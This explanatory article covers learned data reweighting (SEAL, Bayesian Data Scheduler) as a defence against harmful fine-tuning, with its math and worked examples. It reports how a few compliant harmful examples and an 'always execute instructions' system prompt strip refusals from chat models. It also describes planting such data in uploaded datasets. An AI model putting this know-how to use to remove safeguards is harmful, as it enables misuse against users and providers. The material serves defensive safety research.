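# Learned data reweighting as a defence against harmful examples in instruction fine-tuning

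## What is harmful fine-tuning, and what does it mean to reweight the data?

Learned data reweighting is a method for fine-tuning a language model on a dataset that may contain harmful examples. The developer keeps every example, multiplies each one's contribution to training by a number (its example weight), and runs an algorithm to find weights that are small for examples that conflict with safe behaviour. The method is a defence against harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a chat model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, such as requests for malware or help with violence. A short round of training on the wrong data can be enough to do this. Almost all the evidence on reweighting comes from the researchers who designed the methods, and from tests on open models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters.

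### Supervised fine-tuning and refusals

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on pairs of an instruction and a response, so that it learns to reproduce the responses. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the training loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the response tokens:

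$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before token $t$. The sum covers only the response tokens, so the instruction serves only as context. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for each correct token, and a loss of 4 to about 2%. SFT adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over all $N$ examples.

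*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one of the main reweighting methods, uses this length-normalised form. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), another such method, sums the loss over tokens instead, so a long response counts for more than a short one even when both have the same example weight.

The same procedure can teach a model to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes safety training as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured losses over 10,000 steps of plain SFT on refusals. The loss on the refusals fell from 1.284 to 0.013, while the loss on harmful answers to harmful prompts rose from 1.582 to 3.920, although the model never trained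 on those answers in this run. So as the model learned to give refusals a high probability, harmful answers became improbable as a by-product. Another by-product is overrefusal, the rejection of harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* attributes it to harmless wording in the training prompts, which the model comes to associate with refusing.

### How little it takes to undo them

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) produced the founding result on harmful fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions with compliant answers from a public dataset of adversarial conversations, and added a system prompt that told the model always to execute users' instructions. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on these examples for five passes. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and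 the other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers with the worst rating.

Fine-tuning on ten examples raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples and only five parameter updates raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so fine-tuning had made the models more likely to comply in general. Ordinary instruction data had a similar but weaker effect. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used benign dataset, raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%.

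The reason fine-tuning removes refusals so easily is less settled. Qi and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that safety training makes relatively surface-level changes to a model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may still represent safety-related information internally while producing a harmful answer. If so, fine-tuning would mainly break the link between that information and the refusal.

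Newer models are no more resistant to such attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, against 21 models whose parameters anyone can download, including five with special defences. At least one attack made each model far more compliant with harmful requests while largely preserving its general abilities. This was a worst-case test, however, because the attackers had full access to the parameters, could use entirely harmful fine-tuning data, and searched for the most damaging training settings. A customer who uploads a fine-tuning file to a company has much less control over the process.

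### The provider, the user and the two scores

Work on reweighting mostly concerns fine-tuning as a service, where a user uploads a dataset and a provider runs SFT on it, starting from a safety-trained model, and hosts the result for the user. Most of the dataset consists of benign examples of the user's task, such as mathematics problems with solutions. A share $p$, called the harmful ratio, consists of harmful requests with compliant answers. The user may have planted these or may not know about them. Shen and colleagues also consider a developer whose own dataset is too large for people to check by hand.

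The provider controls the training procedure, including the loss, but does not know which of the user's examples are harmful. It also has a safe set of trusted examples, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. Huang et al. and Nguyen et al. assume the provider also has a second set, of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for use before the user's data arrive.

This setting requires control over training. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning depend on this control, since someone who downloads an open model can run plain supervised fine-tuning instead.

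Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider cannot separate harmful examples from benign ones, which is more open to question. When Qi and colleagues ran the 100 harmful examples from their largest attack through OpenAI's moderation service of the time, it flagged only 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. But GPT-4, with the usage policy in its prompt, gave all 100 the worst rating. A good enough judge could therefore already separate overtly harmful examples in 2023, so the assumption fits subtler data better.

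Two scores recur in the experiments. The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful test prompts that a moderation model classifies as harmful, so lower is safer. Huang and colleagues compute it on 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, an open safety dataset. HS is not comparable with the harmfulness rate of Qi and colleagues, because they used different prompts and a different judge, and counted only the worst-rated answers. Fine-tuning accuracy (FA) is the fine-tuned model's score on the task the user wanted it to learn.

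Results for plain SFT give an idea of the problem's scale. Huang and colleagues first trained Llama2-7B on 5,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, some harmful and the rest from SST2, a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative.

| Harmful ratio $p$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS (%) | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| FA (%) | 81.5 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

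FA barely moves between a harmful ratio of 0.05 and one of 0.20, while HS nearly triples. A provider who checked only the user's task would miss the damage. (The low FA at $p = 0$ is probably a case of overrefusal: Huang and colleagues conjecture that the model had overfitted to its refusals and gave them to harmless questions too.)

HS also depends on the size of the dataset. At a constant $p$ of 0.10, it was 13.6 with 500 examples and 75.3 with 2,500, since a larger dataset brings more harmful examples and more training steps. These figures come from a model with light safety training (SFT on a few thousand refusals) and may not carry over to commercial systems.

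### What else a provider can do

Huang and colleagues group defences by whether they act during safety training, during fine-tuning on the user's data, or afterwards as a repair. Reweighting belongs mainly to the second group. Its designers compare it with five other methods.

- SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the user dataset.
- Lisa alternates between training on safe data and training on user data, with a penalty that keeps the parameters from drifting far in either phase.
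- Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, so that refusals withstand the shifts that fine-tuning causes later.
- RepNoise pushes the internal representations of harmful examples towards random noise during safety training, which makes the harmful information harder to recover.
- Booster simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training and penalises the resulting drop in the loss on harmful answers.

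Adding safety examples is the simplest of these, and Qi and colleagues tested it against their own attack. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%.

A practical advantage of Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster is that the provider runs them only once, whereas a defence that acts during fine-tuning may add computation to every user's request. But the three methods have no further influence once the model has gone through its safety training, and Huang and colleagues concede that HS keeps rising with the harmful ratio under all of them.

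### The weighted loss

Reweighting changes the way the examples add up. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss of example $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight. The provider then minimises

$$L(\theta; w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

In ordinary SFT, every weight equals $1/N$. Filtering removes examples judged harmful before training starts, so each weight is either zero or one. (Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes only the size of the training steps.) Learned reweighting also allows weights in between, and an algorithm chooses them. Weights can't be negative because a negative weight would train the model away from an example, which tends to make training unstable.

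The effect is easiest to see in a single training step. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent changes the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta),$$

so the weight scales the push that each example gives. Take 1,000 examples of which 100 are harmful. Under plain SFT the harmful ones hold 10% of the total weight. If an algorithm cuts each of their weights to a twentieth of a benign example's weight, their share falls to about 0.6%, roughly what five harmful examples would have among 900 benign ones.

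Giving an example a small weight slows the model's learning of it but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the model has enough capacity to fit every response in the dataset almost perfectly, as Shen and colleagues assume for one version of SEAL. The same parameters then bring the weighted loss close to its minimum of zero for any choice of positive weights. In that case, the weights matter because they affect the path training takes and because the provider stops training before the model has fitted every response.

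Reweighting can help only if the damage comes from particular examples. An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this for at least one task. Fine-tuning on harmful data alone steadily raised HS and lowered the loss even on harmful answers outside the training set, while fine-tuning on SST2 alone left HS almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues' Alpaca result suggests that other benign datasets behave differently.

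### Where learned weights come from

The idea of learning the weights is older than chat models and comes from image classification, where large datasets contain wrong labels ("noisy labels") or very few examples of some classes. Earlier schemes computed the weight from the example's loss by a fixed rule, and the rules contradicted each other. A high loss can mark a mislabelled image, which should count for less, or an image from a rare class, which should count for more. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argued that the question is ill-defined without a small set of clean examples to settle it. They defined the best weights as those that give the trained model the lowest loss on the clean set:

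$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell_j^{\text{clean}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, one whose constraint is the solution of another optimisation problem. Solving it exactly would require a full training run for every candidate set of weights, so Ren and colleagues looked only one training step ahead and calculated how the clean loss would change if example $i$ counted slightly more in that step. To first order, the clean loss falls in proportion to the inner product of the example's gradient and the average gradient of the clean set. An example that pushes the parameters in the same direction as the clean data gets a positive weight, and one that pushes the opposite way gets zero. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

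*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a small neural network that takes an example's current loss and returns a weight between zero and one. The clean set guides this network's training, so the data determine whether a high loss should raise or lower the weight. In the paper's experiments on rare classes, ten clean images per class were enough to guide the training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the common pattern as a loop in which one gradient step on the clean loss adjusts the weights, and one step on the weighted loss then adjusts the model.

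In SEAL, Shen and colleagues applied the two-level problem to language models, with the safe set in place of the clean images. The substitution is imperfect because refusals have much less in common with mathematics problems than clean images have with the other training images. Clean images belong to the same task as the rest of the training set, so an example that lowers the clean loss also helps with the task. Under the one-step rule of Ren and colleagues, a mathematics example whose gradient is at right angles to that of the refusals would get a weight of zero, the same as a harmful example, even though the user wants the model to learn it. A defence against harmful fine-tuning has to distinguish examples that conflict with the safe set from examples that are unrelated to it.

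## How can the loss on safe data teach a selector which examples to downweight?

SEAL gives each example in the user dataset a trainable number $\omega_i$ and converts the $N$ numbers into example weights with the softmax function:

$$\sigma_i(\omega) = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{\omega_m}}$$

The weights are always positive and sum to one, so raising one lowers all the others. The selector consists of the numbers $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_N$. It contains no information about an example's text, and nobody labels any example as harmful. The selector learns only from losses, so the method must ensure that those losses carry information about safety.

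Shen and colleagues start from the two-level problem of Ren and colleagues, with $M$ safe examples in place of the clean images. Write $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ for the average loss on the safe set and $L(\theta; \sigma(\omega))$ for the weighted loss on the user dataset. The problem is then

$$\min_{\omega}\ L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big), \quad \text{where } \theta^*(\omega) \text{ minimises } L\big(\theta; \sigma(\omega)\big) \text{ over } \theta.$$

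If learning a compliant answer to a harmful request raises the safe loss, the best weights give the answer little influence.

Unlike the one-step rule, the full problem can in theory separate conflicting examples from unrelated ones. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a user example as useful if some model with the lowest possible safe loss also fits that example perfectly. It proves that every exact solution puts all the weight on useful examples. The proof assumes that some model could fit the whole user dataset perfectly, that no such model also reaches the lowest safe loss, and that at least one example is useful.

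Mathematics problems pass this test, because a model can refuse harmful requests and still solve equations. A compliant answer fails if the safe set contains a refusal of the same request. If a harmful request doesn't appear in the safe set, a large enough model could memorise an answer to it and still refuse the requests that do, so the harmful example would count as useful too. In practice the method depends on generalisation. Qi and colleagues found that learning to answer some harmful requests makes a model more likely to answer others. This raises the safe loss.

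### Why a direct solution needs second derivatives

Gradient descent on the weights requires the derivative of the trained model's safe loss with respect to each $\omega_j$. The weights affect this loss only through $\theta^*(\omega)$, so the derivative has to pass through the entire fine-tuning run.

When fine-tuning has converged, the weighted gradients cancel out: $\sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*) = 0$. This is true for every $\omega$, so a small change in $\omega_j$ must move $\theta^*$ by just enough to restore the balance. The size of that movement depends on how fast the gradients change as the parameters move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H = \sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\nabla^2\ell_i(\theta^*)$, measures exactly this. The implicit function theorem, which *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) applies to bilevel problems in general, then gives

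$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{safe}}}{\partial \omega_j} = -\,\sigma_j\,\nabla\ell_j(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*).$$

Without $H^{-1}$, the right-hand side is the inner product from the one-step rule. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training run.

*Tuning-Free Bilevel Optimization* (2024) calls computing the inverse Hessian "prohibitively expensive", and the size of language models supports this. Shen and colleagues train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. That leaves 6.9 million trainable parameters, so the Hessian would have about 48 trillion entries. A program can avoid storing the matrix by solving a linear system for $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$, but it must solve the system again whenever the weights change.

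The formula also requires a single best $\theta^*$. A model that can fit the data equally well in many ways doesn't have one, and its Hessian has no inverse. Other methods instead differentiate through every step of the training run. Shen, Xiao and Chen (2023) point out in *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* that this takes a lot of memory and computation when the run is long.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

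SEAL uses the alternative that Shen, Xiao and Chen developed. It drops the requirement that the model has finished training on the weighted data, and adds a penalty for how far the model falls short:

$$p(\omega, \theta) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(\theta')\right)$$

The second sum is the lowest weighted loss that any model could reach with these weights. The penalty is therefore zero for a fully trained model and positive for any other. SEAL minimises a mixture of the safe loss and this penalty, over the weights and the model at the same time:

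$$\min_{\omega,\,\theta}\ (1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell_m^{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \gamma\, p(\omega, \theta), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

A toy problem from the same paper shows what $\gamma$ does. Suppose we want the smallest $y$, but $y$ must also minimise $y^2$. Only $y = 0$ is allowed. The penalised version minimises $y + \gamma y^2$ and has its solution at $y = -1/(2\gamma)$, which is $-0.5$ for $\gamma = 1$ and $-0.05$ for $\gamma = 10$. So a penalty gives an approximate solution, and a stronger penalty gives a better one. (In the toy problem $\gamma$ can be any positive number. The corresponding quantity in SEAL is the ratio $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.)

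The squared gradient of the weighted loss could also serve as the penalty, since it is zero at a minimum, but differentiating it requires second derivatives. Shen, Xiao and Chen construct a case in which, for every value of $\gamma$, gradient descent with this penalty gets stuck at a point that does not solve the original problem. With the difference in loss values as the penalty, they prove that solutions of the penalised problem approximately solve the original one if $\gamma$ is large enough. Their main condition is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. They cite evidence that networks with far more parameters than training examples can satisfy it. SEAL assumes that such conditions hold when fine-tuning language models.

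### The model, the auxiliary model and the selector

SEAL solves the penalised problem with gradient steps. The minimum inside the penalty requires a second model, so the algorithm maintains two, which both start from the same safety-trained parameters. One of them, $\theta$, trains on the safe set and the weighted user dataset, and will be called the safety-anchored model here. The auxiliary model $\hat\theta$ trains on the weighted user dataset alone. At each step the algorithm draws a safe example $m$ and a user example $j$ (in the experiments, batches of 64) and makes three updates:

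$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\big[(1-\gamma)\nabla \ell_m^{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\sigma_j(\omega)\nabla \ell_j(\theta)\big]$$

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta - \beta\,\sigma_j(\omega)\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\big[\ell_j(\theta) - \ell_j(\hat\theta)\big]\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

The first two are ordinary training steps with step size $\beta$. The third has its own step size $\alpha$ and comes from differentiating the penalty with respect to $\omega$. The weighted loss of the safety-anchored model contributes $\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)\nabla\sigma_i(\omega)$. The minimum weighted loss also depends on $\omega$ through the best parameters $\hat\theta$, which shift when $\omega$ changes. The loss surface is flat at a minimum, so a small shift in the parameters changes the loss by a negligible amount. We can therefore hold $\hat\theta$ fixed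 and differentiate only the weights, which gives $\sum_i \ell_i(\hat\theta)\nabla\sigma_i(\omega)$. This result is Danskin's theorem, and it is why the method needs only first derivatives.

Subtracting one from the other leaves each example's loss gap, $\ell_j(\theta) - \ell_j(\hat\theta)$, which determines how its weight changes. A large positive gap means that $\hat\theta$, trained only on the user's data, fits the example well, while $\theta$, which must also fit the safe set, does not. The example probably conflicts with the safe set, so the update lowers its weight, whereas a negative gap raises it.

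Danskin's theorem holds exactly only if $\hat\theta$ is at the minimum. *Unlocking Global Optimality in Bilevel Optimization* (2024) describes a version of the penalty method that runs several gradient steps on the auxiliary variable before each update of the others. SEAL runs one step, so its auxiliary model lags behind the weights. Since the two models start out identical, every loss gap is zero at first, and the selector has nothing to learn from until the models differ.

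The reliability of the loss gap also depends on how well the safety-anchored model trains on the user's data. When a benign example comes from a task that is new to the model, the auxiliary model learns it and its loss on the example falls. If the safety-anchored model learns the example too, the gap stays small, as it should. But if $\gamma$ is so low that the safety-anchored model hardly trains on the user dataset, the gap becomes large and the example resembles a harmful one.

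Shen and colleagues kept $\gamma$ low. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it started at 0 and rose by 0.03 in each of three passes through the data, so it never exceeded 0.09 and the safe loss kept more than nine tenths of the weight. They describe the low early values as a warm start on the safe loss, before a stronger penalty makes the solution more accurate, but the penalty was still weak when the schedule ended. If the update is applied exactly as written, the imbalance is even larger, because the softmax weights average $1/N$, or about 1 in 112,000 in the main experiments, which further shrinks the user examples' gradients. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts SEAL to medical data, multiplies the weights by $N$ so that they average one.

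The main experiments probably avoid this problem because of their choice of safe set. It consists of 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers that also supplied the benign part of the user dataset. The safety-anchored model can therefore learn to fit benign user examples from the safe set alone. A safe set of refusals would not teach it to solve the user's mathematics problems, and with the same low $\gamma$ those problems could lose weight along with the harmful examples.

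### Doing without the auxiliary model

The auxiliary model needs a second forward and backward pass over every user example, and when all parameters are trainable it also requires memory for a second full model. Shen and colleagues therefore propose a memory-efficient variant, and their experiments use this variant rather than the full algorithm. It assumes that a large enough model could bring the loss on every user example close to zero. The minimum inside the penalty is then about zero whatever the weights are, so its gradient vanishes. The raw loss takes the place of the loss gap:

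$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\ell_j(\theta)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

Xiao and colleagues make the same assumption in their proofs and call it separable data. Their measurements suggest that it doesn't hold for realistic training runs. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SEAL's user dataset without selection, the loss on that dataset was still 1.27, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 28% for each correct token. They acknowledge that without the assumption one may have to estimate the minimum loss with extra training and subtract it, which is the purpose of the auxiliary model.

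The variant can tolerate an offset in the loss that is the same for every example. If every example had a loss of 1.27 under the auxiliary model, subtracting 1.27 from all of them would change nothing, since softmax weights depend only on differences between examples. But examples differ in how predictable they are. Even a well-trained model will have a much higher loss per token on an open-ended answer than on a multiple-choice one, and using the raw loss counts that difference as a sign of conflict with the safe set.

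The trade seems poor for models trained with LoRA. Shen and colleagues justify the near-zero loss by the case in which all of a model's billions of parameters are trainable and far outnumber the examples. With LoRA, only 6.9 million parameters are trainable, about 60 for each example in the main experiments, and an example can be hundreds of tokens long. A second set of LoRA parameters would also take up little memory, because both models could share the frozen parameters. The variant would therefore save mostly computation, which is the reason Shen and colleagues give for using it.

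A later method, from *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also subtracts one loss from another. It scores each token by its loss under a model fine-tuned on useful task data minus its loss under a model fine-tuned on harmful data, and discards the tokens with the highest scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a user dataset has four examples, with losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 3.0 under the safety-anchored model. All four selector parameters start at zero, so each weight is 0.25 and the weighted mean loss is 1.2.

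The update needs the gradient of the softmax. Raising $\omega_j$ increases the example's own weight at the rate $\sigma_j(1-\sigma_j)$ and decreases the weight of every other example $i$ at the rate $\sigma_i\sigma_j$. Adding up these effects over the whole dataset gives a simple rule for the weighted mean loss $\bar\ell = \sum_i \sigma_i \ell_i$:

$$\frac{\partial \bar\ell}{\partial \omega_j} = \sigma_j\,(\ell_j - \bar\ell)$$

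An example's weight falls if its loss is above the weighted mean and rises if its loss is below it. One full-batch step of size 2 has the following effect, leaving out the constants $\gamma$ and $1/N$, which only rescale the step.

| Loss | Loss minus mean | Gradient | New $\omega$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.175 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.150 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
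| 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.450 | −0.90 | 0.09 |

The weighted mean loss drops from 1.2 to about 0.82, with no change to the model. Almost two thirds of the high-loss example's weight has moved to the other three examples.

SEAL draws batches of examples instead of using the whole dataset, and individual steps then look odd. Every loss is positive, so under the memory-efficient update even the first example, with a loss of 0.5, loses weight whenever the algorithm draws it. It loses less than the fourth example does, and it gains a little each time the algorithm draws one of the others. Over many draws the average movement has the same direction as the full-batch step. (Shen and colleagues also use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's steps, so the sizes in the table are only illustrative.)

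So far nothing shows that the fourth example is harmful. The auxiliary model can help distinguish between two examples that both have a loss of 3.0 under the safety-anchored model. The first is benign but hard, perhaps a long answer full of unusual names, and its loss under the auxiliary model is only slightly lower, at 2.9. The second is a compliant answer to a harmful request, which the auxiliary model has learned, so its loss under that model is 0.5.

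| | Safety-anchored model | Auxiliary model | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard benign example | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmful example | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If these two examples made up the whole dataset, with weights of 0.5 each, a full-batch step of the memory-efficient variant would not change the weights, because both losses equal the mean. With the loss gaps, whose mean is 1.3, the same step of size 2 moves the selector parameters to 1.2 and −1.2 and the weights to about 0.92 and 0.08. In a larger dataset of mostly easy examples, the raw loss would lower the weights of both examples.

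Shen and colleagues print a few of the examples that their selector ranked highest and lowest, and the low-ranked ones for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are consistent with this account. One is an encouraging answer to someone asking how to train a dog to attack people. The other two are harmless. One answers a reading question about an English village and opens with "No, sweetie", and the other says in a single sentence that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels. Shen and colleagues describe the bottom of the ranking as either low-quality or harmful, which fits the "sweetie" answer. But three examples are too few to show how often the selector penalises answers for being unusual.

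The softmax selector also tends to concentrate weight on a few examples. If the losses in the four-example dataset stayed fixed and the steps continued, the weights would keep changing from 0.32, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.09. The example with the lowest loss would gain until it held all the weight, because its loss is always below the mean, even though the second and third examples are nearly as good. In real training the losses keep changing and training stops early, but Shi and colleagues still found substantial concentration when they trained SEAL's selector on its original datasets with Llama 3.1. The top 5% of examples held 42% of the total weight, and the top 20% held 64%.

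To reduce this concentration, they add a term that rewards evenly spread weights (high entropy). If the losses are fixed and the two terms count equally, the best weights are proportional to $e^{-\ell_i}$, or about 0.36, 0.32, 0.29 and 0.03 for the four examples. In the experiment, the share of the total weight held by the top 5% of examples fell to 13%. Shi and colleagues argue that concentration makes the ranking unreliable because most examples end up with weights near zero that barely differ. This matters for SEAL because it keeps only the ranking.

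### From weights to a training set

After training the selector, SEAL sorts the user dataset by weight, keeps the top $p$% and discards the rest. It then fine-tunes the safety-trained model on the kept examples, weighting them equally, so an example just above the cutoff counts as much as the top one. SEAL therefore learns soft weights but uses them only to filter the data, and how much this hurts the result depends on where the cutoff falls. In the main experiments, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the two larger models trained this way to those of plain SFT more often than not.

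Because only the ranking carries over, the selector can be trained with a different model from the one the user wants. For Merlinite-7B, Shen and colleagues trained the selector with the smaller Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) to save computation. A provider can also reuse the selected examples whenever it fine-tunes on the same dataset again.

In "top $p$%", $p$ is the percentage of examples the provider chooses to keep. It is separate from the harmful ratio, also written $p$, which the provider doesn't know. The two are easy to confuse in the main experiments because Shen and colleagues discarded about as many examples as they had reason to suspect. They kept 80% of the 112,000 user examples, and about 22,000, or 20%, came from conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. A provider could achieve this match only by guessing the harmful ratio correctly.

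## How can the weights be learned while the model is being fine-tuned?

SEAL trains a model alongside its selector, then discards that model and fine-tunes a fresh copy on the examples it has kept. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which keeps the model instead. BDS alternates between training the model for one step and updating the example weights, and the provider delivers the model that results from the last step. The provider doesn't discard any examples or choose a cutoff. By default, BDS learns one number $\omega_i$ per user example and converts these numbers into weights with softmax, as SEAL does.

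BDS avoids a second training run, but because all the weights start equal, the model trains on the harmful examples as strongly as on the others until the scheduler lowers their weights. Continued training on the safe set has to undo any early damage. SEAL's second run, by contrast, starts from a model that hasn't been trained on the harmful examples.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference uses probabilities to describe what we know about an unknown quantity $h$. The prior $p(h)$ is the probability of each possible value before we see any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid h)$ is the probability of the data $D$ if $h$ has that value. The posterior $p(h \mid D)$ is the probability of each value given the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

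In BDS the unknowns are the model's parameters $\theta$ and the scheduler's parameters $\omega$, and the data are the user dataset and the safe set. Hu and colleagues factorise the posterior as

$$p(\theta, \omega \mid D_{\text{user}}, D_{\text{safe}}) \propto p(D_{\text{safe}} \mid \theta)\;\frac{p(D_{\text{user}} \mid \theta, \omega)}{p(D_{\text{user}} \mid \omega)}\;p(\theta, \omega).$$

To calculate these factors they turn losses back into probabilities, with $e^{-\ell}$ as the likelihood:

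$$p(D_{\text{safe}} \mid \theta) \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} e^{-\ell_m^{\text{safe}}(\theta)}, \qquad p(D_{\text{user}} \mid \theta, \omega) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(\theta)}$$

If an example's weight is zero, its factor equals one for every model, and the example provides no evidence about $\theta$.

The denominator $p(D_{\text{user}} \mid \omega)$ measures how well models in general can fit the user dataset with these weights. Without it, weights could score well just by favouring examples that are easy for any model. Computing it exactly would require averaging over all possible models, so Hu and colleagues use only the model $\hat\theta$ that best fits the weighted user dataset. The fraction then becomes $\exp\big(-\sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\hat\theta)]\big)$, whose exponent contains SEAL's loss gap.

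The resemblance goes further. With flat priors, the most probable $\theta$ and $\omega$ are those that minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell_m^{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(\omega)\big[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\hat\theta)\big].$$

This is a constant multiple of SEAL's penalised objective, with $\gamma$ set so that $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = N/M$. Most of the BDS experiments use 1,000 user examples and 1,000 safe ones, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$, whereas $\gamma$ is at most 0.09 in SEAL's schedule.

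### Gradient steps with noise

BDS doesn't look for the most probable parameters directly. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an algorithm for drawing random samples from a posterior. Each step moves the parameters towards higher posterior probability and then adds Gaussian noise:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_h \log p(h \mid D) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

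Suppose the posterior of a single number is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Without noise, the steps would shrink the number to 0, its most probable value. Adding noise keeps it moving, and with $\eta = 0.1$ its values over a long run have a variance of about 1.03, close to the correct 1. The step uses only the gradient of the log-posterior, which does not depend on the unknown constant in the posterior and can be estimated from a batch of examples instead of the full dataset.

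Applied to BDS, with $B$ user examples and $B$ safe examples per batch, SGLD gives two updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big(\log p(\theta) - \frac{M}{B}\sum_{m \in \text{batch}}\ell_m^{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \frac{N}{B}\sum_{j \in \text{batch}}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell_j(\theta)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\varepsilon$$

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\omega\Big(\log p(\omega) - \frac{N}{B}\sum_{j \in \text{batch}}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell_j(\theta)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\varepsilon$$

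The second update contains the raw loss because Hu and colleagues assume that $\hat\theta$ fits the user dataset almost perfectly, so $\ell_j(\hat\theta) \approx 0$. Apart from the prior, noise and constant factors, this update is the same as SEAL's memory-efficient one, so BDS has the same weakness when benign responses are unpredictable.

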